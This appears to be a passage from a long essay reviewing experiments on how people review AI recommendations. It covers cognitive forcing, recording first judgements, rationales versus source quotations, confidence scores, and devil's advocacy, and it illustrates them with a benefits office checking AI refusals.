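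Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forms of cognitive forcing. The button did about as well as the required first judgement, but the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports Buçinca's view that participants disliked being made to think, though the ratings show the dislike was fairly mild. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the forcing designs an average of 3.62 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex. Across all the designs with AI, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so an organisation that chooses the interface its reviewers like best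 may choose the one that leads them to check the AI's answers least.

The benefit also depended on need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people high in this trait, cognitive forcing raised the share who got both ingredients right despite a wrong AI suggestion from 2% to 11%. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, though this increase may be due to chance. But on the simpler task of finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Need for cognition may therefore matter most when the decision is difficult.

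### Later tests

The heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues was a harder test, because the AI became less accurate during the trial. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Half of them saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

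Judging first did not help. The two groups scored about the same over the whole trial. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52% and the other group scored 65%, but with 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, that gap could be chance. The averages and spreads that Schlicker and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial is good evidence that judging first had no large benefit when the AI failed completely, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

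The participants' first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the trial, while the answers people gave with the AI got worse. In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so anyone who changed an answer to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Only 12.5% of participants volunteered afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. Those who had judged first were no more likely to notice the decline.

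Vejandla and colleagues (2026) had 373 people assess the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with a biased AI. Here too, three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect, particularly among people low in need for cognition, according to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026).

Showing people only part of the AI's answer had worked better in a similar setting. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Biased recommendations influenced people's decisions, but when the AI only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending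 what to do, people kept to their own unbiased judgement. This suggests that changing what the AI tells people may help more than changing when they see it, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports the clearest success from requiring a first judgement. Trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Those who chose before seeing the AI's recommendation were more accurate and copied misleading recommendations less often. Nearly all the advantage came from cases where the AI was wrong. Trainees who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than those who had no AI.

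Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer outputs. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written execution plans, which list the steps a system proposes to follow, and the resulting drafts. Each person did five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step. Participants first rated whether the output was ready to use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third group did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

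The only significant difference in overreliance was between the group that looked for assumptions, which accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and the group that imagined a failed step, which accepted the most. Neither group differed clearly from the control group, so the experiment does not support the abstract's claim that the assumptions question reduced overreliance.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences among participants and tasks, found that people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of judging an output accurately. But it also found that people judged flawed outputs more accurately than sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted results. If right and wrong judgements were coded in reverse, that would explain both findings, and the analysis would favour the assumptions question. Whether either question helped is hard to say until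 this contradiction is resolved. People also answered all the questions after seeing and rating the AI's work, which was too late to prevent anchoring.

Partial explanations have had moderate success. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one, or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who cite the work, say that full explanations reduced it more. If so, there was little reason to withhold part of the explanation. Need for cognition affected the results here too, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026).

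### Why the results differ

Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that attempts to reduce overreliance have had mixed results because there is too little theory behind the research, which measures whether people follow the AI without explaining how its output affects their thinking. The experiments on cognitive forcing also differ in so many ways that several explanations for the mixed results remain possible.

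**Task difficulty** sets a limit on what a first judgement can achieve. For decisions with two possible answers, the catch rate is roughly

*catch rate* = *share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer first judges correctly* × *share of those first answers that the reviewer keeps*

In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, so a first judgement could have corrected the AI on only about half of them. Difficulty may also have mattered in the psychiatric study, since people may find it hard to predict violence from a short description. But difficulty does not explain the heart-sound trial, in which people's first answers were better than their final ones, so they failed at the second step, keeping those answers.

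Falling confidence may explain why. Among physicians who judged first, confidence in the first answer fell from block to block, although its accuracy did not. They had no feedback, so the only new information was that the AI's answers kept differing from their own. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the system, because their confidence dropped earlier than their trust in the AI. By the end, though, both had fallen by about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

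The **stated accuracy** of the AI, 96%, gave participants a good reason to doubt themselves. Suppose a physician expects to be right on 80% of recordings, believes the 96% figure, and assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to their own. When the two disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the physician can compare the possibilities:

- physician right and AI wrong: 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032
- AI right and physician wrong: 0.20 × 0.96 = 0.192

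The AI seems six times as likely to be right as the physician, so the physician should switch. If the physician knew that the AI's accuracy had fallen to 50%, the same calculation would favour their own answer by four to one. Recording a first judgement does not correct an outdated belief about the AI. This seems the most convincing explanation of the failure, but Schlicker and colleagues gave everyone the same figure, so their trial cannot test it.

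If the explanation is right, organisations should update the accuracy figures they give reviewers, and may need to add a warning. In three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of tissue samples, and a message stressing that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from its advice.

Reviewers might also keep more of their right answers if they had to **explain why they changed their minds**. In the heart-sound trial, participants could switch without giving a reason. The trainee teachers had chosen both a plan and a reason before they saw the AI's recommendation, so they had something to compare it with. But requiring people to write does not always help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards poor choices. Without a warning, people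 followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A well-timed warning reduced this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the result with no warning or with the warning alone. However, these people were replying to a warning, not explaining why they had changed an earlier answer. None of these experiments compared reviewers who had to explain a change with reviewers who did not.

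A first judgement can also give the reviewer false reassurance when the AI agrees with it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement. Agreement is reasonable evidence that a decision is right when the reviewer and the AI tend to make different mistakes. But if a caseworker and the AI both misread the same ambiguous payslip, their agreement will end the review with the mistake uncorrected.

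### When a first judgement is worth the time

A first judgement is most useful for finding the files that need a closer look. Suppose that 16 of the 100 errors the office's caseworkers would make without AI are on the 40 files the AI gets wrong, and the other 84 are on files it gets right. The caseworkers would then disagree with the AI on 108 files. They would be right on 24 of these, and the AI would be right on 84.

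If the reviewers always kept their first answer, the office would have 100 errors, and if they always switched to the AI's, it would have 40, the same as without review. To do better than the AI, they need a way to tell the 24 files where they were right from the 84 where the AI was right. Suppose they check the original documents whenever they disagree with the AI, and end up keeping 21 of their 24 right answers and 7 of their 84 wrong ones. That leaves 26 errors, of which 16 are mistakes the reviewers and the AI both made, so no disagreement prompted a check.

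Reviewers would spend most of their time reading each file well enough to have an opinion and settling disagreements, since choosing "approve" or "refuse" takes seconds. At 12 minutes per file and 30 minutes per disagreement, the 1,000 files would take 254 hours a week, the reviewing time of eight or nine caseworkers. An office with only two caseworkers could limit the procedure to the 200 low-confidence files and the random sample of 40. But if they disagreed with the AI on one file in five, even those 240 files would take 72 hours, 12 more than two caseworkers have. A 30-second delay would add at most two hours to reviewing the same files.

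The office should first test whether its caseworkers can judge the files without the AI. It could give them a few dozen past cases, including some that the AI got wrong, and see how many of those they get right. If they get few right, asking for a first judgement will mostly produce mistaken disagreements, and the office should look for better evidence or a more specialised reviewer. If they do well alone but give up their right answers after seeing the AI's, the office should concentrate on how they settle disagreements.

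First judgements suit decisions that a person can make from the case file, such as reading a scan or assessing an application. They work poorly for a coding agent's permission prompts because the programmer would have to guess each command before seeing it. Before a long task, the programmer could instead list the files and services the agent should need, then compare that list with the agent's plan. This is similar to a first judgement but would happen only once per task, and none of these experiments tested it.

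Reviewers must also tolerate the procedure. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in medicine or law to accept the extra effort more readily than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand it. Too many interruptions can cause problems even among professionals. *Who Does What?* cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. An organisation could require a first judgement on all high-risk cases and a random tenth of routine ones. The sampled routine cases would still show how well reviewers judge without AI and give them some practice at it.

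### Recording both answers

In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants guessed which of two countries had the larger population and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI message, gave a final answer and rated their confidence again. The AI always recommended the country the participant had not chosen, so the experiment cannot show whether people respond to differences in AI accuracy. But recording answers before and after the AI's message separates helpful changes of mind from harmful ones, and an office can do the same with real recommendations.

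The software should save the reviewer's first answer, the time and the reviewer's confidence, and prevent later edits to this record. It should then save the AI's answer, the model version, the reviewer's final answer and their second confidence rating. The table shows what the office can learn from the three answers when a later check finds that "approve" was right.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened |
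|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Refuse | Approve | The reviewer caught an AI error |
| Approve | Refuse | Refuse | The reviewer gave up a right answer |
| Refuse | Approve | Approve | The AI corrected the reviewer |
| Refuse | Approve | Refuse | The reviewer overrode a right output |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | The reviewer and the AI made the same mistake |

If the office recorded only final answers, it could not tell a reviewer who gave up a right answer from one who was wrong from the start. The first may need more confidence or a better way to settle disagreements, while the second may need training or clearer evidence.

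The reviewer's first answer is independent only if the reviewer cannot guess what the AI recommended. An office could unintentionally reveal the recommendation by sending every recommended refusal for human review, as European law may encourage. If 300 of the 340 files in a queue are recommended refusals, a caseworker who opens one can probably guess the AI's answer. Adding more recommended approvals would make the queue less predictable, but reviewing them would take more time. The software also has to hide other clues, such as a risk score in the file list or a half-written refusal letter.

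The office will focus mostly on disagreements, because its reviewers have to settle them. It should also have someone who has seen neither answer judge a small random sample of the files on which the caseworker and the AI agreed, since their shared mistakes will not show up anywhere else.

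## Showing evidence that lets a reviewer find an error

A caseworker who chose "approve" and then sees that the AI recommends "refuse" has to work out which is wrong. Many systems then show an explanation, often a few sentences of reasons that the model writes with its recommendation. Several experiments have found that written reasons make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is right, even though designers hope that reviewers will notice bad reasons. Reviewers seem to do better with material they can check the answer against, such as the rule that applies and the page of the file that the AI relied on.

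### Rationales that raise agreement

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, measured the effect in a real competition, the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. At the screening stage, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, passed or failed 48 entries. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone from the language model GPT-4, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

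Evaluators who saw AI recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who did not. When the AI recommended failure on a factual criterion, adding a rationale made no clear difference to how often people agreed. On criteria that called for personal judgement, people who read a rationale followed the AI 12 percentage points more often than people who saw only its recommendation. Experts and non-experts behaved alike. Rationales probably had more influence on judgement criteria because readers can check a factual claim against the entry but have little evidence for checking a claim about originality, so good writing sways them more.

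Records of mouse movements fit this reading. People who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially if the recommendation came with a rationale. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

Agreeing with the AI more often is not a problem if the AI is usually right. A later conference paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but the group given rationales did no better than the group given only recommendations. The newest version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, finds that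 recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because people who read rationales more often rejected entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. The versions differ on whether AI with rationales led to better decisions than no AI, but in each, adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions. Decision quality was measured by agreement with the panel, and another panel might have preferred other entries.

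Marusich and colleagues (2026) similarly report, in an abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup, that written explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong AI predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. The more persuasive explanations may also have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

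Lane and colleagues point out that a language model produces its rationale by the same process as its recommendation, and that the rationale does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. If the model has misread a budget, its rationale will probably repeat the misreading confidently. A reviewer can therefore learn very little about whether the recommendation is correct from how well the rationale reads.

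### Making the check cheaper than the task

Some explanations do help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort and benefits of doing the task against those of relying on the AI. An explanation can change that choice if using it to check the AI's answer takes less effort than doing the task alone.

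Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. An explanation saves people almost no effort in a small maze, because they can easily find the exit themselves. In a large maze, checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for a route. A long written description of the same route could take as much effort as solving the maze, so people would have little reason to read it.

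The studies varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay, and all three affected overreliance. The last study estimated how much people valued different explanations by adapting a method psychologists use to put a price on mental effort. These results support the account, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can see that a line crosses a wall. A caseworker may need training to see that a payment does not count as income.

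A simple version of the account shows what it means for the office with 1,000 recommendations a week. A check is worth a reviewer's time if

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the AI error rate, *h* is the share of errors that the check would expose, *L* is the number of minutes of work the reviewer would give to avoid letting one error through, and *c* is the number of minutes the check takes.

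Suppose *p* is 4% and *L* is 100 minutes. Reading the whole file takes 12 minutes and would be worth only 4 minutes to the reviewer, even if it exposed every error. A display that lets them find three-quarters of the errors in 2 minutes is worth 3 minutes, so they have a reason to use it. A rationale that exposes only 5% of errors is worth 12 seconds but takes 30 seconds to read, so they might as well skip it.

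If the AI improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, the 2-minute check is worth only 45 seconds of the reviewer's time, and a reviewer who weighs only their own time will stop doing it. The check then has to be quicker, or the reviewer needs another reason to do it. A family that loses its benefit would set *L* much higher than the caseworker does.

### Quotations, verdicts and confidence scores

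In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared several ways to help people judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker assisted the participants, who were recruited online. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Because these parts were separate, the researchers could show some and hide the rest.

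One group of raters worked without help, and nine other groups each saw a different display. The groups averaged about 72 people. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. The table shows how often raters were right about these sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
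|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the fact-checker was right and much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Quotations helped raters when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This may be because the fact-checker's searches found useful pages even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, although raters spent the longest on that display.

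The evidence that showing reasoning and verdicts does harm is stronger than the evidence that showing quotations helps. The harm was far too large to plausibly be chance, and it appeared again when raters could earn a bonus for accuracy. Quotations produced the only significant improvement among nine displays, and with that many comparisons, one modest improvement could be chance.

Quotations were the better display in almost every situation where these raters could have improved on the AI fact-checker. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did best when it was right, and if the rates in the table stayed the same, that display would beat quotations whenever the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time. But below about 24%, accepting every verdict without review would beat both displays. More skilled reviewers would have different rates, so an organisation would have to measure those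 of its own reviewers.

**Confidence scores** did not prevent overreliance, even when added to the full display. Raters who saw the fact-checker's overall verdict with its confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. The fact-checker's confidence was at most 62% on all 280 sentences, and its display labelled even 65% as "low", so the raters were relying on verdicts marked as low-confidence. A number may have made the verdict look more carefully measured than it was, though the experiment didn't test that. Jain and colleagues cite other work suggesting that uncertainty expressed in words may be more effective.

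A score may also measure the wrong thing. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) chose not to display a single measure of certainty in *VArify*, a system for checking AI answers about food science. One available score measured how closely a name in the question matched a name in the database, but a close match can still be incorrect. In a benefits office, a score of 99% might mean only that software has read the digits on a payslip clearly, but a reviewer could easily think it means the refusal is right.

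Confidence was more useful for deciding which sentences people should check. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. When people without AI help judged the 280 low-confidence sentences and the researchers accepted the AI's verdict on the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%. When people also had quotations, accuracy was 91.3%, or about 70 fewer errors than the AI made alone. However, these figures use the majority vote of several raters on each sentence, and the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. An office with one caseworker per file should expect a smaller gain.

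Quotations also stopped improving accuracy once the raters had more experience. In a later round, the raters were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences without help, and the full display with confidence scores lowered this to 70.0%. An organisation that tests a display on new staff may therefore need to test it again once those staff have more experience.

### Research after seeing the answer

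Telling reviewers to look things up does not guarantee that they will find errors. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people answered two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In one study, 192 people gave an answer, questioned the chatbot GPT-3.5 and could then revise. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but the chatbot was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

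People in the other study had more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated a first opinion, read an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right (it was right on 75% of the questions). Half of them also received a checklist GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its own answer.

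People became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, but the research did not raise their accuracy above the AI's. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any claim in the answer made people more confident in its conclusion. This can mislead reviewers, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, a caseworker who confirms the applicant's employer, address and household size may feel that they have checked a refusal, even though its only mistake is in the income.

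The lists of things to check did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Among the first 67 participants, the lists made people slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the other 39, who had a bonus for right answers and slightly different instructions. The quality of the lists may explain the result. Experts thought only about 40% of the items were likely to be useful to a non-expert. A model that could identify its false claims would probably not have made them, so it is poorly suited to pointing out errors in its own answer.

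Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them did better than everyone in the main experiment. This group was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. The experiment also had no group that did its research first and saw the AI's answer afterwards, so it cannot show how much of the problem came from seeing the answer first. Lee and colleagues observed similar behaviour in five students who used an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. The students started with the answer and searched the tables for entries that matched it.

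### Citations in court files

The most encouraging results for source passages come from a task with long documents and precise rules. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can issue a default judgment in favour of the company that sued. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes to check around 55 pages per request against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

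The researchers built an assistant that judges whether a case satisfies each requirement. A language model selects quotations and tables from the filings, and ordinary software then looks for each one in the original document and discards any it cannot find. The model writes its recommendation from what remains. The reviewer sees the recommendation, a short explanation and the quotations, and can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

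In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. Half worked with the assistant and half without. Students with the assistant judged requirements 5.3 percentage points more accurately on average and took 25.9% less time. The gains were largest where a reviewer had to search many pages for one fact. For example, accuracy rose from 86% to 95% on the balance of the debt and from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment. These requirements meet the condition in Vasconcelos's account, because confirming a date on a highlighted page takes much less time than finding it in 55 pages.

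Much of the improvement came from fewer mistaken rejections. On the requirements serious enough to block a judgment, students with the assistant wrongly rejected 9% of valid cases, compared with 18% for students without it. Students with the assistant caught 9 of 11 defective cases, compared with 8 for those without it, a difference too small to mean much. But they caught slightly fewer incorrect debtor addresses, 12 of 19 compared with 13.

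Apart from these defects in the filings, the assistant itself made mistakes. Students who used it corrected most of them, but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without it had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone. This difference would meet the harder of the two standards for a review, but it was not statistically significant.

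No group received the recommendations without citations, so the experiment cannot show how much the citations contributed. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, with 206 law students, that offers a hint. Students finished about 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality when AI highlighted passages in legal complaints, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

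The law students also differed from court staff in ways that could affect the results. They were new to the task, had more than twice the usual time and used the assistant for a single session. Students with and without the assistant worked from an explicit list of requirements, which may have improved the unaided students' results too. Court staff who use the assistant every day might learn its weaknesses, or they might stop opening the pages it cites. Worledge and colleagues plan to study this at the court over a year.

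### One refusal on two screens

Suppose the office's AI recommends refusing a family of three, and the screen gives this rationale:

> The applicant earns €2,650 a month, which is above the limit of €2,400 for a household of three. The May payslip confirms steady work with the same employer. The household therefore does not qualify.

The rationale reads well and is nearly all true. A caseworker could confirm the limit, the employer and the household size, and approve the refusal, because nothing in the rationale shows that €400 of the pay should not count.

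A better screen for the same case would show the following before the recommendation:

| Item | What the caseworker sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Limit for three people: €2,400 a month. Count regular pay and leave out one-off payments. | The published regulation |
| Payslip for May | Basic pay €2,250, back pay for March €400, total €2,650 | An image of the original document |
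| Mismatch | The AI counted €2,650. Regular pay is €2,250. | A fixed calculation that does not use the AI |

The caseworker can now see that the AI included back pay and that the family's regular income is below the limit, without having to judge how well the AI reasons. If the payslip had shown basic pay of €2,650, the caseworker could have confirmed the refusal from the same screen in a few seconds, so the screen should also reduce mistaken challenges.

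The mismatch helps reviewers find errors because it appears much more often when the AI is wrong. Suppose the calculation finds a mismatch in 60% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones. In a week, it would flag 24 of the 40 wrong recommendations and about 19 of the 960 right ones. More than half the flagged recommendations would be wrong, compared with 4% of the whole queue. A fluent rationale accompanies right and wrong recommendations about equally often, so seeing one leaves the chance of an error at about 4%.

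The other 16 wrong recommendations would have no flag. Reviewers might take the missing flag as a sign that the recommendation is correct, much as the British readers of mammograms overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked. The screen should therefore show the rule and the payslip for every case, and list the checks the software has made. "No difference in regular pay" is an accurate label, while "verified" would suggest that someone had also checked the household size and the applicant's identity.

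Putting the documents above the recommendation is meant to stop people from reading the answer first and then looking for support, as they did in the experiments by Recchia and Lee. Lee and colleagues' own system shows a summary of the retrieved evidence first, and the answer appears only after the user ticks a box to say they have reviewed it. Lee and colleagues tried the system with six food-science researchers and no comparison group, so it is not clear how much the order helps. A user can also tick the box without reading anything.

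### Evidence from outside the AI

The payslip exposes the AI's mistake because the AI did not write it. A summary of the payslip by the same model would probably have repeated the €2,650 income. Asking the model to defend its answer has a similar weakness. In the chatbot study by Recchia and colleagues, people reached the right answer in 72 conversations about questions the model had got wrong when asked directly. In 40 of these, they had drawn contradictory statements from the model or combined what they learned from different questions. If the model had made the same mistake consistently, they would have found no contradictions.

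Evidence can be more or less independent of the AI, and each step away from it exposes a different kind of error.

| What the reviewer sees | Error it can expose | Error it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's summary of a document | A contradiction in the AI's own account | A figure that the AI misread |
| A quotation that software has found in the original | An invented or altered quotation | A relevant page that the AI never selected |
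| The complete original file | A page or condition that the AI overlooked | A false or missing document |
| A record that the AI never received | A false or missing document | A mistake in that record |

The court assistant mostly provides quotations, though the complete file is also available. For each check, it retrieves only four or ten pages from the filings, depending on the requirement. If the page that disproves a claim is not among them, the recommendation can be wrong even when every quotation is accurate. Reviewers need a quick way to search the rest of the file, particularly when the AI reports that something is absent.

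Lee and colleagues describe a scenario in which their system links pineapple to heart disease. The database records that pineapple contains ozone, but the sentence it cites is about pineapple treated with ozone. A user who reads the original sentence can find that mistake. But when the relevant fact was missing from both the retrieved material and the user's own knowledge, the user had no way to notice. In the benefits office, a caseworker can't learn from the file that an applicant lost their job last week, however the file is displayed, and has to ask the applicant or the employer.

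That takes too long to do for every file. The office could reserve it for refusals that depend on a single document, for cases where the caseworker and the AI disagree, and for a small random sample. It would also be useful to record which source settled each case. If calls to employers often contradict the files, highlighting the files better will not fix the problem.

The same principle applies to a coding agent that asks permission to run a command. If the agent says "This cleans up temporary files", that is a rationale. The programmer would learn more from a list of the files the command would delete, produced by a separate program that simulates the command. If the list includes last month's backups, the programmer can see the danger at once, however reasonable the agent's description sounds. Some commands are hard to simulate, for instance because they download a script and run it.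 For those, the permission prompt should mark the effects as unknown instead of substituting the agent's description.

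## Assigning a person or a program to argue against the AI's answer

Good evidence does little to help reviewers who read it only for support for the AI's answer, as many people seem to have done when they researched GPT-4's answers. One remedy is to have someone argue the other side. Researchers have studied this for more than fifty years, mostly in groups discussing a single large decision, and have recently tried language models as the critic. They have rarely tested it on one person reviewing a queue of cases.

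### How the procedures run

In **devil's advocacy**, an organisation assigns someone to argue against a proposal, whatever that person thinks of it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began to hear a case against each candidate for sainthood, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The advocate might argue that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. In a typical business version, half of a group drafts a plan and lists the assumptions behind it. The other half attacks both but offers no plan of its own. The first half then revises its plan, and the two halves repeat the process until everyone can accept the result.

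In **dialectical inquiry**, the critics also argue for a rival plan. If half the group proposes a new factory because it expects demand to grow, the other half assumes demand will fall and plans for that. The group then debates which assumptions to accept and bases its final plan on them.

**Authentic dissent** is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. An organisation cannot assign it but can make it more likely, for instance by having two people judge a case separately.

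In the benefits office, a devil's advocate would look for weaknesses in a recommended refusal. Under dialectical inquiry, the critic would also build the best case for approval. An authentic dissenter would be a second caseworker who had read the file and thought the family qualified.

### Structured argument compared with consensus

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared both structured methods with ordinary consensus-seeking among middle managers working on strategic plans. Groups that used either method made better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported rethinking more of their own assumptions but were less willing to accept the group's decision. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time, which is encouraging for an office that would use such a procedure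 daily.

Argument may help by drawing out what group members know individually. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), groups that used either method produced significantly better recommendations than their average member, while consensus groups did not. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy on a task in which each member holds facts the others lack, so the group can find the best option only by combining them. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal friction.

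Some experiments use a comparison closer to AI review, the "expert approach". *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes this as managers basing a decision on analyses and proposals from staff experts. A caseworker with an AI recommendation is in much the same position. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with the expert approach, and its results favoured devil's advocacy. In a later experiment, reported in Valacich and Schwenk (1995), *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, groups with a devil's advocate considered more options and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.

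Researchers have never settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students. The case studies involved practising managers, but case studies usually have no comparison group.

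Individual experiments also disagree. Schweiger and colleagues found no difference between the methods. In the business game in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), dialectical inquiry left companies better placed for the long term and participants more satisfied. But *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* reports that it did no better than a consensus method when groups worked online. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, blamed some of the confusion on the tasks, since many early comparisons asked people to predict an outcome from several imperfect cues.

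These experiments provide little evidence about the risk that matters most when an AI is usually right, that the critic will talk reviewers out of a correct answer. Judges can rate one business plan above another, but they cannot easily count the right plans that a critic ruined. Tasks that divide facts among group members have a right answer, but experimenters usually distribute the facts so that members initially prefer a wrong one. Almost anything that disrupts early agreement can then help, whereas in an office whose AI is right 96% of the time, most early agreement is correct.

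### Assigned and authentic dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigned dissent works. Her account of two experiments appears in Spirituality & Health. In the first, participants sat behind partitions and discussed compensation for an injured person by computer. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages that seemed to come from the rest of the group were prewritten. Some participants saw everyone agree. Others saw one member argue for a high sum, with the same arguments presented either as a sincere opinion or as a response to the experimenter's request for a devil's advocate.

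Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original position.

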